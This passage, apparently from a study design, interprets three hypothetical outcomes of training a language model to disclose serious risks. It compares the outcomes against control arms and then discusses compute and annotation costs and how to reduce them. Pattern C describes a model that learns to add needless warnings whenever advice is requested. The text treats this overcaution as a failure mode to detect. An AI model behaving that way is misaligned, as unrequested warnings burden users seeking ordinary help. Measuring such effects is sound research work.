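In each of the three patterns below, the untouched model discloses 40 percent of serious risks. The gains and the change in needless warnings compare the full objective with ordinary value training, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Exam accuracy stays within its limit in all three patterns.

| Result | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure after self-training | 44% | 44% | 44% |
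| Disclosure after ordinary value training | 52% | 63% | 52% |
| Disclosure after random pairing | 51% | 62% | 63% |
| Disclosure under the full objective | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Average gain in the left-out domains | 14 points (7 to 21) | 2 points (−5 to 9) | 13 points (6 to 20) |
| Domains with a gain | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Change in needless warnings | 1 point (−2 to 4) | 0 points (−3 to 3) | 9 points (6 to 12) |
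| Gain on the sealed agent tasks | 12 points (4 to 20) | 0 points (−8 to 8) | 1 point (−7 to 9) |

Pattern A supports the claim, provided the intervals for the comparisons with self-training and random pairing also exclude zero. The full objective beats ordinary training by more than 10 points, needless warnings barely change, and the gain extends to a different type of task. Random pairing does no better than ordinary training, so pairing prompts that pose the same conflict seems to matter. But the sealed result comes from only one domain, so its interval covers uncertainty about tasks and seeds, not about how the model would behave in other kinds of agent work.

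Pattern B would look just as good to a developer who compared only the trained and untouched models, because disclosure rises from 40 to 65 percent, the same 25 points as in the original example. But self-training accounts for 4 of those points and rewarding single answers for another 19, which leaves 2 for the consistency objective. Since the upper end of the interval is 9 points, the result counts against the claim. The result doesn't show that values fail to generalize, because ordinary training also raised disclosure in domains absent from its training data. The developer could use the simpler method and investigate why it worked.

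In pattern C, all eight domains improve and the average gain exceeds 10 points, so the rotation results alone would have been convincing. However, needless warnings rise by 9 points, random pairing works almost as well as the full objective, and the agent improves by only 1 point. Most likely, pressure to agree taught the model to add warnings whenever someone asks for advice. The decision rule counts this result against the claim because the upper end of the interval for the sealed tasks is below 10 points.

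The decision rule included agent tasks in the claim, so pattern C counts against the claim even if those tasks were always too different from advice. A narrower claim about advice requests would need a fix for the needless warnings and a new trial with new sealed domains.

### Cost and what to drop first

Computing is unlikely to be the largest expense for a small model. Africa and Mani report that 100 runs took 6 to 12 hours in total, with ten jobs running at a time on two Nvidia H200 processors each. That is 120 to 240 processor-hours, and the proposed trial needs a similar number of runs (104). Reinforcement learning could cost several times as much because the model has to write new replies throughout training.

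The human work is harder to reduce. If writing and checking a scenario takes ten minutes, the 1,600 serious-risk test prompts alone take about 270 hours. The developer also needs harmless requests, training prompts and realistic agent tasks, as well as people to check the judge's decisions.

A small laboratory should first cut the number of prompts per domain. Going from 200 to 50 saves about 200 hours of writing. If r is 0.1, this lowers the equivalent number of independent prompts only from 77 to 68. The loss is larger when domains behave more alike. If r is 0.02, the number falls from about 321 to 202.

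The laboratory could next reduce the number of training runs by including the self-training and random-pairing arms only in the sealed test. The main comparison controls for fine-tuning in general because both of its arms get the same amount. However, the laboratory would learn less about why the full objective worked, and it would have to drop the second condition for the left-out domains before registering the plan.

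Another option is to leave out two domains at a time, which gives four folds. Each domain still serves as a test once, but the results for the two domains in a fold come from the same trained models. With only the two main arms and two seeds per arm, the rotation takes 16 runs. The sealed test uses another five seeds per arm, which brings the total to 26 runs, a quarter of the original number.

The laboratory should keep at least six domains. If all six improve, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03, but with five domains the lowest possible p-value is 0.06. The laboratory should also keep the ordinary value training arm, because without it pattern B would be mistaken for a success, and the sealed tasks, because without them pattern C might be too.

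If money remains, repeating the trial on the next base model would be more useful than adding prompts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study in which researchers fixed their protocol in March 2026 and then ran it on models released later, so they couldn't have adjusted their choices to suit those models' results. A developer who did this would also need a new sealed domain.
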